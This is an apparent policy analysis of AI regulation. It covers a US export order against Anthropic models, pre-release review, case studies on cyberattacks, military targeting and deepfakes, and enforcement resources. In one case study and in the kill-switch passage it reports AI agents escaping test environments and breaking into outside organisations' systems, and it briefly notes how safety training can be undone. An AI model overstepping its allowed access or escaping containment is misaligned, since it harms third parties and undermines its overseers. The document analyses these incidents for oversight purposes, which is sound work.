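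Rozenshtein suggests another theory, in which the model's answer is the export. If a model gives a user instructions for building a cyberattack tool that the regulations control, those instructions may themselves be "technology", and the user has certainly received them. This avoids the problem of release, but it covers only dangerous answers. A ban on all foreign use would then be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop such answers, which is the factual point the two sides disputed. Also, Commerce's letter restricted the named models and did not mention particular outputs.

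The provisions Commerce cited are a further difficulty. One section of the regulations lets BIS require licences where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia but not Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for that fear, but says a requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country or use, has no precedent. Commerce also cited a section of the 2018 Act on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. That section is not limited to a few countries, but it doesn't settle whether using a model is an export.

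The government's position is easier to defend as a precaution than as a reading of the law. The export lawyer Loveless notes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and an official who fears that a weakness exposes dangerous capabilities may reasonably stop access before settling the details. But the legal theory applies most clearly to the few foreign employees who handle weights, and the order mainly affected the public. It also kept away some of the people best placed to repair the safeguards. BIS took a legally safer approach in November, when it limited Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres by regulating the chips, which are clearly exported goods.

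### The Legion suit

A court may never decide the question. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company that employs developers in Canada, sued the US government in the federal court in Washington. The company had built its product on Fable 5 and asked the court to cancel the order, which it said had done its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

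Legion complained that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, TechRadar reports in *'Way out of line'*. It also argued that the order exceeded every statute the government might rely on, including the emergency powers law behind many US sanctions. That law allows wider restrictions on services than the export regulations do, but an amendment protects "informational materials", which Legion contended covers a model and its answers. Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. The doctrine had been central to the Supreme Court's February decision striking down President Trump's emergency tariffs.

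Commerce lifted the requirement a week after Legion sued. As of early December, no ruling or dismissal had been publicly reported. The government can now argue that there is nothing left to cancel, and Legion can answer that Commerce can still send another letter.

### Review before release

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed the much milder Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, he was due to sign a stronger draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. Also in May, another White House adviser, Kevin Hassett, compared a security review then under study to the approval of new drugs.

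Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) develops classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other trusted partners, which the developer and officials choose together. The public may have to wait longer than these partners.

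Under the AI Act's systemic-risk tier, a developer can calculate for itself whether a model's training has passed 10^25 FLOP, and must notify the Commission if it has. The American threshold, by contrast, is classified, concerns only cyber capabilities, and creates no duty to notify anyone. Section 3 also rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models.

Officials had until 1 August to design the arrangement. The White House completed it that month but does not plan to publish it, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. The arrangement reportedly excludes open-weight models. If so, the review does not cover the releases that nobody can reverse. Anthropic, by contrast, could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because it controlled every copy.

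The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps. Developers can decline to take part, the tests may cover too little, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. Fable 5 illustrates the last problem. By Anthropic's account, the US government, a British government institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing the model's safeguards before release, but the order still came three days after launch. A review can establish roughly what a model can do, but it probably can't find every way round the safeguards.

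The scheme may also not be fully voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes how much permanent testing machinery it creates. The disclaimer about licences applies only to the order's section on reviews, and another section preserves agencies' existing powers. Commerce could therefore demand an export licence ten days later without formally contradicting the president.

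On 26 June, according to Mayer Brown, another developer said it had shown its new models to the government and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners, which it called a short-term step. Anthropic has since promised officials expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. No law required either company to cooperate, but both had seen what might happen if they didn't.

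### Proposals for a permanent review agency

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, wants Congress to replace this arrangement with a statutory agency. He distinguishes two things the government lacked in June: a trusted body to check claims about a model, and a law that lets someone act on the results. If the agency had no legal powers, officials would end up relying on export controls again. If officials had the powers but no credible evaluator, they would issue orders based on untested claims.

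Rasser would build the agency around CAISI and require a 30-day review before each release, with outside validation and written findings. For an urgent threat it could carry out a 72-hour review and then impose a temporary order. The government would have the burden of proof, and an order would lapse if the agency did not justify it in writing within 30 days. Companies could challenge it in court. The remedies would depend on the finding:

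| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow way round the safeguards | A repair and monitoring |
| Moderate help with misuse | Conditions on release, narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk capability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions and required repairs |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

In June the two sides would have disagreed about which row applied, because Anthropic's account fits the first row and Sacks's fits the third or fourth. A scale of remedies would have helped only if someone both sides trusted could have checked the claim within days. Rasser thinks such a check is feasible because the agency would test one specific claim against results it already had from the pre-release review.

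The main objection is that the developers would capture such an agency, or that whoever held power would politicise it. CAISI gives critics some grounds for this, since the Commerce Secretary can dismiss its leaders at will and its mission has changed with the administration. Rasser replies that the June order already looked like capture, because it began with one company's private report to a cabinet secretary about another company's product. He proposes fixed, staggered terms for the agency's leaders, public findings, competing outside evaluators, limits on moving between the agency and industry, and funding from Congress instead of company fees. Under his proposal, the law would also expire unless Congress renewed it.

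These safeguards address the worry about political influence better than the worry about industry influence. Rasser's claim that an agency would carry strictly less risk of capture than the present system is too strong. A private call to a minister can distort one decision, and in June the government reversed that decision in under three weeks. A captured agency could set the terms of every release for years, for example by requiring tests that large developers can easily afford and small ones can't. Written findings and court review would make such favouritism easier to detect, but a start-up might go out of business before it could complain.

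Congress has also considered a narrower statutory power, to shut AI models down. *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (DW, 2026) reports that two congressmen, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act in response to a July incident in which a pre-release OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into a start-up's systems. Such a power would supply the clear authority that Commerce lacked in June. On Rasser's argument, a credible evaluator would still have to decide when to use it.

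## What each approach covers and misses

The June 2026 order cut off a teacher in Toronto who used Fable 5 to plan lessons, because officials feared that someone else would use it to attack computers. A rule on uses would not have affected the teacher, but it might not have stopped an attacker either. Critics can dispute every step of the argument for each approach.

### The argument for regulating uses

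1. AI causes harm when someone uses it.
2. One model has many uses, and most of them are harmless.
3. Therefore legal duties should depend on the use.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* argues that rules for general-purpose models are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". The same model can write children's stories that are unsuitable for children, contracts that expose a client's secrets, and computer code that contains security flaws. A rule for the model has to ignore the differences between these risks, because the model's uses share only technical features such as its size and training compute.

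AI can do damage before its developer has sold it to anyone, which challenges the claim that harm arises in use. A thief can copy the weights of an unreleased model, and this year AI agents have entered real organisations' computers while developers were testing the agents. Supporters of regulating uses can answer that testing is also a use, by the developer. The claim then holds for harm during testing, but regulating uses only addresses that harm if the law covers testing, and the AI Act mostly excludes testing before release.

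Counting harmless uses can also mislead, because one harmful use may outweigh all the rest. A model might help millions of people with homework and one person with a biological weapon. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* addresses this problem with what it calls the risk chain. Someone building such a weapon must turn an idea into genetic data, the data into a live pathogen, and the pathogen into something they can grow, test and spread. Several of these steps require special materials and a laboratory, so a government can screen orders and license researchers without restricting harmless uses of the model. This argument is good for biology as long as AI doesn't make those steps much easier, but it is weak for cyberattacks, where the attacker may need little more than the model, a computer and an internet connection.

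Duties on users, such as writing a risk assessment, only help if the users are likely to carry them out, and criminals will not comply. Article 2 of the AI Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the obligations it places on deployers.

The usual answer is that criminal law already covers these people. According to *Risk without borders*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, EU legislators left such gaps partly on purpose. They did not want to outlaw the same conduct twice, and checking what individuals do with AI at home would require mass surveillance. But the institute thinks the threat of prosecution deters less when AI makes a crime easier and more tempting. That seems right, particularly for crimes that people can commit anonymously from another country.

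### The argument for regulating building blocks

1. Some capabilities are dangerous whatever use the developer intended.
2. Nobody can recall a model's weights after their release.
3. Chips are detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and few companies make them.
4. Therefore legal duties should apply early, to chips and models.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips are detectable, excludable and quantifiable. They are detectable because large training runs need data centres that are hard to hide. They are excludable because a government can keep a physical object from someone, which it can't do with a published algorithm. They are quantifiable because officials can count chips and add up their performance.

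Critics of the first premise point out that few capabilities are dangerous in everyone's hands. A model that finds software flaws helps the people who repair them as much as the people who exploit them, which is why Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to defenders. Whether the capability does harm depends on who has it and who gets it first. Supporters of early controls can accept this and argue that someone must therefore choose who gets access before the model is widely available. That choice disadvantages everyone left out, including honest defenders at small companies.

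Published weights can't be recalled, so a government relying on this fact has to decide before release, when it knows least about the model. It also can't stop a developer in another country from publishing something equally capable. The counterargument is that wrongly withholding a harmless model is the less serious mistake, because the developer can still publish it later. Even a few months' delay gives software companies time to find and repair flaws. This reasoning holds only until an equally capable model is published.

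The features of chips that Sastry and colleagues list make them easy to regulate, but chips may still be the wrong thing to regulate. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* warns that regulators are drawn to technical properties because these are simple to define and measure, even though they are often poor proxies for harm. A supporter of regulating chips can reply that a blunt rule may be better if it works and a more precise one doesn't.

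The paper itself accepts technical rules as a last resort, on three conditions. Rules on uses must be demonstrably impractical for the risk in question. The harm must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. The technical rule's benefits must exceed the damage it does. The paper gives nuclear safety as an example of a field where waiting for harm would make no sense, and treats catastrophic misuse of AI as a similar case.

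These conditions make the two arguments compatible by making rules on uses the default and reserving rules on building blocks for harms that are both extreme and beyond the reach of ordinary law. The conditions also put a burden of proof on governments that US chip policy has not clearly met. A limit that applies equally to a Chinese hospital and a Chinese weapons laboratory may well meet the first two conditions, but showing that it meets the third requires an estimate of what the hospital loses.

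### Rules that cover too much or too little

Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive if it covers conduct that doesn't cause the harm in question, and under-inclusive if it misses conduct that does. A rule can be both. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* gives the example of a compute threshold, which could cover a large climate model and miss a program that spreads misinformation using little compute.

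Rules on uses have the same problem. They cover a CV-screening tool even if it is unusually fair, and they may miss a harmful use that nobody thought to list. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the problem comes from fixed rules, whether or not they are about technology. The alternative is a standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care. Courts can fit a standard to each case, but it leaves companies less sure what they must do. Technical laws tend to be fixed rules because engineers like numbers and officials like tests that are easy to apply.

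The four cases below involve both kinds of error. For each, we ask who has a legal duty that could have prevented the harm.

### A Chinese open-weight model used for a cyberattack

Suppose a company in Hangzhou publishes the weights of a capable model. Someone in Lyon downloads them, runs the model on a rented server, and uses it to break into a hospital's network.

The attacker has committed a crime under laws that cover cyberattacks whatever the tools. The AI Act's rules on uses add almost nothing, because attacking a computer is not one of the nine banned practices or the high-risk uses in Annex III. The Act does have cybersecurity requirements, but as the Elcano Royal Institute points out, they mostly protect AI systems from attack and do little about attacks that use AI.

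The institute checked the Act against nine kinds of malicious use. It found extensive rules for only one, state surveillance and oppression. Four others, including cyberattacks and fraud, had partial or indirect coverage. The remaining four, including biological weapons, had almost none. This somewhat understates the coverage of the Act's rules for general-purpose models, because the Code of Practice names both cyberattacks and biological weapons among the dangers signatories must examine.

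Those rules are the part of the Act most likely to matter here. They apply to the Hangzhou company if it has placed the model on the EU market, even free of charge. The company must test whether the model helps with cyberattacks, and reduce that risk, only if the model is in the systemic-risk tier. Below that tier, the open-source exemption may also remove most of the company's other duties.

Testing would help only if it led the company to change the model or keep the weights private. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for attack tools, but anyone with the weights can train it further until it stops refusing. The company can't monitor the Lyon server or cut it off.

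US export controls apply even earlier. They may have delayed or weakened the model by making it harder for the Hangzhou company to get chips. Once the model is published, they have no effect on the attack, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, and a French cloud company can normally buy those chips without a licence. The US also never controlled published weights, since the Biden administration's abandoned entry for model weights excluded them.

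Neither approach, therefore, gives anyone but the attacker a duty to prevent the attack after the model is downloaded. The hospital has to rely on its own defences and on the security of the software it buys, which a separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers. This is the step in the risk chain that governments can still influence once the model is public.

### Military targeting

The United States used AI on a large scale in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was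 at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in that strike.

The AI Act would not cover US forces using such a system in Iran, or a European army using one. Article 2 excludes AI systems to the extent that they are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor.

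*Recital 24*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, gives two reasons for this in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The first is that national security is the sole responsibility of the member states under the EU treaties. The second is that public international law, which includes the law of armed conflict, is a more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force.

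An exclusion that depends on purpose is easy to apply to a missile but hard to apply to software that can change its purpose in an afternoon. artificialintelligenceact.eu sets out what the recital says about systems that cross the line:

- If an army uses a system that a company sells for civil purposes, the army's use is outside the Act.
- If a company sells one system for both civil and military purposes, the company must comply with the Act, but the army may still use the system as it likes.
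- If anyone uses a military system for civil purposes or policing, even temporarily, the Act applies and the user must make sure that the system complies.

The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page describes a narrower exemption, for systems "exclusively designed" for these purposes. The article itself also covers use, so an ordinary AI office assistant falls outside the Act when an intelligence agency uses it for national security work.

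The military exclusion is harder to apply when the same model serves civil and military customers. Suppose a developer sells one model to hospitals, a police force and an army, and each builds its own system around it. The Act covers the hospital and police systems but not the army's. However, Article 2(3) excludes only AI *systems*, while the paragraphs on research and testing mention both systems and models, so the difference in wording may well be deliberate. If it is, the developer keeps its duties for a general-purpose model on the EU market even though one of its customers is an army.

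Those duties can change what the army gets. To reduce systemic risk, the developer might train the model to refuse to plan cyberattacks, and the army's copy would then also refuse unless the developer made a special version. In a paper sponsored by PrimerAI, which sells AI to defence customers, the Atlantic Council argues that civil rules on general-purpose AI could limit the tools available to armed forces, or make them more expensive, despite the formal exemption. Registers of AI models could also show an enemy which models military tools are built on. The sponsor has an interest in light regulation, but the paper also recommends that defence bodies adopt civil safety tools and technical standards where they can.

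Military AI can also move into civilian life. According to Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, some European companies that develop military AI also supply the police. Justinas Lingevičius, a researcher at Vilnius University, says there that the line between civilian and military AI is "increasingly blurred" and that the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems. The Act's articles do not, but the recital discusses these systems at some length.

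The recital's solution may be hard to carry out. If an army lends the police a system that picks out people in drone footage, the police must make it comply with the Act. They will need technical documentation, test results and information about the training data, none of which the Act required the manufacturer to produce. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, says more generally that dual-use AI blurs the boundary between areas of regulation that used to be separate. According to a post on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, the national security exception will probably create more legal uncertainty. Each member state is responsible for its own national security, so a government that wants to avoid the Act has a reason to classify more uses of AI as national security.

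US export controls mainly aim to limit other countries' military AI, so they don't affect how American forces choose targets. The law of armed conflict applies to those forces, but it contains no detailed requirements for testing software. If the press reports about Minab are right, the failures there included old data and too much trust in a machine. The Act's rules on data and human oversight address similar failures in civil systems, but they don't cover military targeting systems. They will apply to software that ranks warehouse job applicants, for example, from December 2027.

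### An agent that enters an outside system during a test

In January 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's computer systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this and three similar incidents. A partner company had built the tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

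Anthropic did not find the January incident until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, missed a set in which the model also had internet access. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious. It says it has notified everyone affected.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the AI Act if they take place before a system or model is on the market or in service. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to collect data and check compliance. The January test fits this definition badly, because it was supposed to be a simulation and took place in the real world only by accident. If the early version was not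 yet on the market, the exclusion therefore probably applies. Oddly, a company that tests its AI on the public by mistake may have no duties under the Act, although it would have them if the test were deliberate.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines two ways around the exclusion. Once a systemic-risk model is covered, its developer must manage the risks over the model's whole life, including development before release. Companies that sign the Code of Practice also promise to continue developing such a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. A developer that expects to sell a model in Europe therefore can't ignore what happens in its tests, even if the Act does not regulate each test directly.

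The other way depends on whether the developer's own staff were already using the model. Matteo Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the Act generally covers AI that a company uses only internally. Under one of the Act's recitals, a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. If engineers were already using the early version of Claude to write code, the model might count as on the market before any customer had access to it. But the Act's definition of putting a system into service for one's own use refers to use "in the Union", so work done only in San Francisco may not count.

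Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal use, and accepts that tests before such use probably fall outside it. A separate exemption for scientific research would not help a developer much, because it covers only AI developed and used solely for that purpose. He explains this limit by comparison with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes laboratory research on small quantities under controlled conditions from product development, and a commercial model in training is much closer to product development.

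US export controls did not apply either, since Anthropic exported neither chips nor weights. California's SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about internal use, because it requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. But a break-in at one organisation would normally fall far below its threshold for catastrophe. Laws against hacking generally require intent, and it would be difficult to show that anyone at Anthropic intended the break-in.

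Neither approach clearly requires a developer to isolate its tests, to check afterwards whether an agent got out, or to tell the victim within a fixed time. The January break-in went undiscovered for seven months, which shows why the last two requirements matter. The break-in is also the case that best supports building-block rules, because the danger came from the model's abilities before anyone had chosen a commercial use for it. Existing American controls miss it because they are designed to keep technology from foreigners.

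### An app that makes sexual deepfakes

The AI Act's ban on nudification apps applies from 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Until then, EU law dealt mainly with people who spread fake sexual images and the platforms that carried them. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group that supported a ban on the tools themselves, noted that laws such as the Digital Services Act mainly address how the material spreads. The AI Act already required a label on deepfakes, but a label does little for the person depicted.

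The text published by the European Union bans AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio to show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or to show the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Providers break the law if they sell or offer a system whose purpose is to make such material. Providers of general image generators also break it if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and to correct misuse.

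The recitals by the European Parliament and Council give examples of those measures. A provider can remove sexual images from the training data, train the model to refuse, filter requests and results, or let people report abuse. The measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably work, although they need not be perfect. If someone finds a way round a filter, the provider must respond. How it can reasonably respond depends partly on whether the provider still controls the system or has released it as open source.

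The ban leaves out cartoons, nude pictures of unidentifiable people, and changes to an existing intimate image that reveal nothing more, such as a new background. An app can still make intimate images of people who consent if it has a reliable way to obtain and prove their consent. Doctors can use AI images of a patient's body in an emergency when the patient is unable to consent. Investigators and testers may generate child abuse material where national law gives them a defence, since otherwise nobody could check whether a filter works.

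This rule targets a use, but it affects the design of systems that have many other uses. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* had suggested that a technical rule, such as requiring filters in image generators, might be justified for sexual deepfakes because people can make them instantly, cheaply and in large numbers. The EU has adopted much the same idea, but as a standard of reasonable care instead of a numerical threshold. That should reduce over-inclusion, since a company with good filters can keep selling its image generator, but it leaves companies uncertain how good the filters must be.

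The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). That may do little to deter an anonymous website with no office in Europe. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular sites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge the ban, but the sites' operators had more than four months' notice after its publication.

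The largest legal gap is the Act's exemption for purely personal use. A photographer who uses the app for work breaks the ban, but a teenager who makes a picture of a classmate at home probably does not. If the teenager publishes the picture, criminal law is likely to apply. An EU directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalize publishing such images where this is likely to cause serious harm. If the teenager never shares the picture, its legality depends on national law, which varies.

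The ban also applies to systems and does not mention models. It therefore covers someone who builds an app around an image model's weights, but may not cover someone who publishes only the weights. Export controls can't fill this gap. Many image models run on a single gaming graphics card, so a chip rule strict enough to stop them would have to cover ordinary home computers.

### Results for the four cases

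| Case | Rules on the use | Rules on building blocks | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight model used for a cyberattack | Criminal law, for the attacker; the AI Act adds almost nothing | AI Act duties for the Chinese developer, with risk testing only in the systemic-risk tier; US licences for exporters of chips | Use of the model after the download |
| Military targeting | Law of armed conflict, for the armed forces; the AI Act does not apply | AI Act duties for the developer if the model is also on the EU's civil market; US chip controls on exports to adversaries | Specific requirements for testing, data and human oversight |
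| Agent that enters an outside system during a test | AI Act probably does not apply before release | AI Act duties over the model's whole life, for the developer of a covered systemic-risk model; SB 53 for catastrophic risks | A clear duty to isolate tests, detect break-ins and notify victims promptly |
| Sexual deepfake app | AI Act ban, for providers and professional users; criminal law for many who publish the images | No specific rule; chip controls have no practical effect | Private users who share nothing, and possibly weights published without an app |

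## Who enforces the rules and with what means

In the EU, national authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces those for general-purpose models. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the controls on chips. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models but cannot order anyone to change them.

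### Whom the authorities have to watch

Building blocks such as advanced chips are easier to police than uses when the manufacturer first sells them, because a few companies make the chips while millions of people and firms use AI. Later sales are harder to police. Nvidia's chips usually go to a server manufacturer, which sells to distributors and cloud companies, and these may resell the servers or rent them out. Someone can lie about the destination at any of these steps. Since November, BIS has also needed to know who is renting. A data centre reaches the new rule's limit with about 95 servers of H100s, which can fit in one room.

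Far fewer companies have duties for general-purpose models than handle AI servers. The AI Office sent its first formal questions to more than 30 companies in August 2026, though the total number of developers is higher. Developers also have little reason to hide, because they advertise their models and most want European customers, whereas chip smugglers try to avoid detection. This difference probably matters more than the number of companies. The main exception is a developer that gives away its weights and has no business in the EU. The AI Office can write to such a company but may have no way to collect a fine.

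Rules on uses take the most people to enforce, and the EU has divided the work among national authorities. Each member state had to name two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. A notifying authority approves the outside bodies that assess some high-risk systems before sale. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on sale, and it can request documents, evaluate a system and impose fines. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points included only eight of the 27 member states, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament.

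By 17 June, artificialintelligenceact.eu rated the choice of national authorities clear in nine member states, partly clear in twelve and unclear in six. Austria, one of the six, had set up an AI service desk under its broadcasting and telecommunications regulator but had not appointed a market surveillance authority. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* page uses an asterisk to mark countries whose choice still awaits final adoption.

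*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, a count by the law firm CMS, gives almost the opposite impression and says that the member states did notify their authorities as required. Both accounts may be right, since a government can send the European Commission a long list of existing inspectorates before its parliament has given them powers over AI. Germany's law naming its network regulator as the main authority was still a draft when CMS wrote. Ireland, which announced in September 2025 that it was ready, had designated about 15 authorities, according to Euronews (2025).

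The delay does little harm to the rules on hiring software, which don't apply until December 2027, but it matters more for the bans and the duties to inform people, which are already in force. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 70* page, states must also give their authorities adequate money, staff and technical means, which an authority that exists only on a list doesn't have.

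A national authority would supervise the supermarket's CV tool, because the vendor built it on another company's model. The AI Office supervises a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, according to GRC Report's *Europe Starts Enforcing Key Provisions of the AI Act*. The Omnibus gave the AI Office this extra work.

### What the authorities can see

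The AI Office can ask the developer of a general-purpose model for technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline (European Commission, *Article 91*). If the answers are not enough, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so (European Commission, *Article 92*).

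In July 2026, the European Commission specified how far such an evaluation can go in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. The Commission can demand the weights, the source code and access to the computers that run the model, up to everything the developer's own employees can see. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer can't watch what the testers are trying. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with the developer and other providers over at least the previous 12 months.

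It is less clear whether officials can question a developer's staff. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, reports that the Commission reserves the right to do so. The law firm Orrick (2024) read the Act as giving the Commission no direct power to conduct interviews or inspections unless it acts as a market surveillance authority. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interviews, so Orrick's reading looks right for models. But the exception may now matter more, because the AI Office supervises the products that developers build on their own models.

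The AI Office has too few staff to make full use of its powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit with the new powers has 36 people. McNeil reports that the AI Office was adding 38 people, which may be a count of new posts across the office. Either figure is well short of the 160 that the think tank Pour Demain recommends for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, as cited by Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A team of 36 can read answers from 30 companies but could not thoroughly test 30 advanced models, and Christoph adds that few outside experts are qualified to help.

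CAISI is no bigger. According to Rasser, it has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, or about $12 million a year. Its British counterpart spends around ten times as much. Rasser cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year.

CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations and has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It has more practice at examining models than the AI Office, but its access depends on the developers' continued goodwill. The AI Office has a much stronger right to examine models.

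BIS mostly sees paperwork, such as licence applications, customs declarations and the records it can demand from exporters. To find out what happened to a chip afterwards, BIS usually has to send someone to look, and abroad it needs the host government's cooperation. Its budget of about $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year had to cover every kind of dual-use export, from missile parts to chips. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026. In early 2025, BIS had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, a region that includes four of the five countries the November rule singles out for their risk of diversion.

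### What the authorities can order

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can "request" that a developer comply, reduce a systemic risk, restrict a model's sale, or withdraw it when it finds a problem with a general-purpose model. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine. If a developer offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, on a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act.

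The penalties scale differently. This table takes the EU ceilings from Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* and the European Commission's *Article 101* page, and the US ceilings from the export control statute. Where a row gives two amounts of money, the higher one applies.

| Breach | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| AI Act, banned practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
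| AI Act, misleading a national authority | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover |
| AI Act, breach by the provider of a general-purpose model | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| US export controls, civil | $300,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction |
| US export controls, criminal | $1 million per violation, and up to 20 years in prison for individuals |

Christoph gives 1 percent as the ceiling for a model developer that withholds information or refuses access. This appears to be a mistake, because Article 101 sets the 3 percent ceiling for these breaches too. The 1 percent ceiling applies to misleading national authorities or the bodies that assess products.

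EU fines depend on a company's turnover, while US civil fines depend on the value of the deal. Christoph estimates that a fine of three percent of Alphabet's turnover would be more than €9 billion, even if the breach concerned one minor model, though the Commission must keep fines proportionate. A small reseller that smuggled $160 million of servers could owe $320 million, which it probably wouldn't have. Prison is a more realistic deterrent for the owners of such a company, if the United States can arrest them.

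BIS can also cut a company off from American goods. In April 2018 it barred the Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE from buying any, and within weeks ZTE had stopped its main operations. ZTE paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow to get the order lifted. A cloud company whose business is renting out Nvidia chips would be at least as vulnerable to such an order, so it has good reason to stay well within the rules even if BIS rarely inspects it.

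### What the EU has done so far

Sources date the Commission's first use of the powers it gained in August 2026 from 24 August to 1 September, apparently because they describe different events. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed them two days later in an interview published in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission issued a statement on 1 September, which was covered in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

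The recipients were in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Commission has not named them. More than 30 had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. According to Virkkunen, these developers had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, specifically how they prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them.

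In March, before the Commission had its enforcement powers, an AI Office official complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including the training summary. The official said some smaller providers had been more forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

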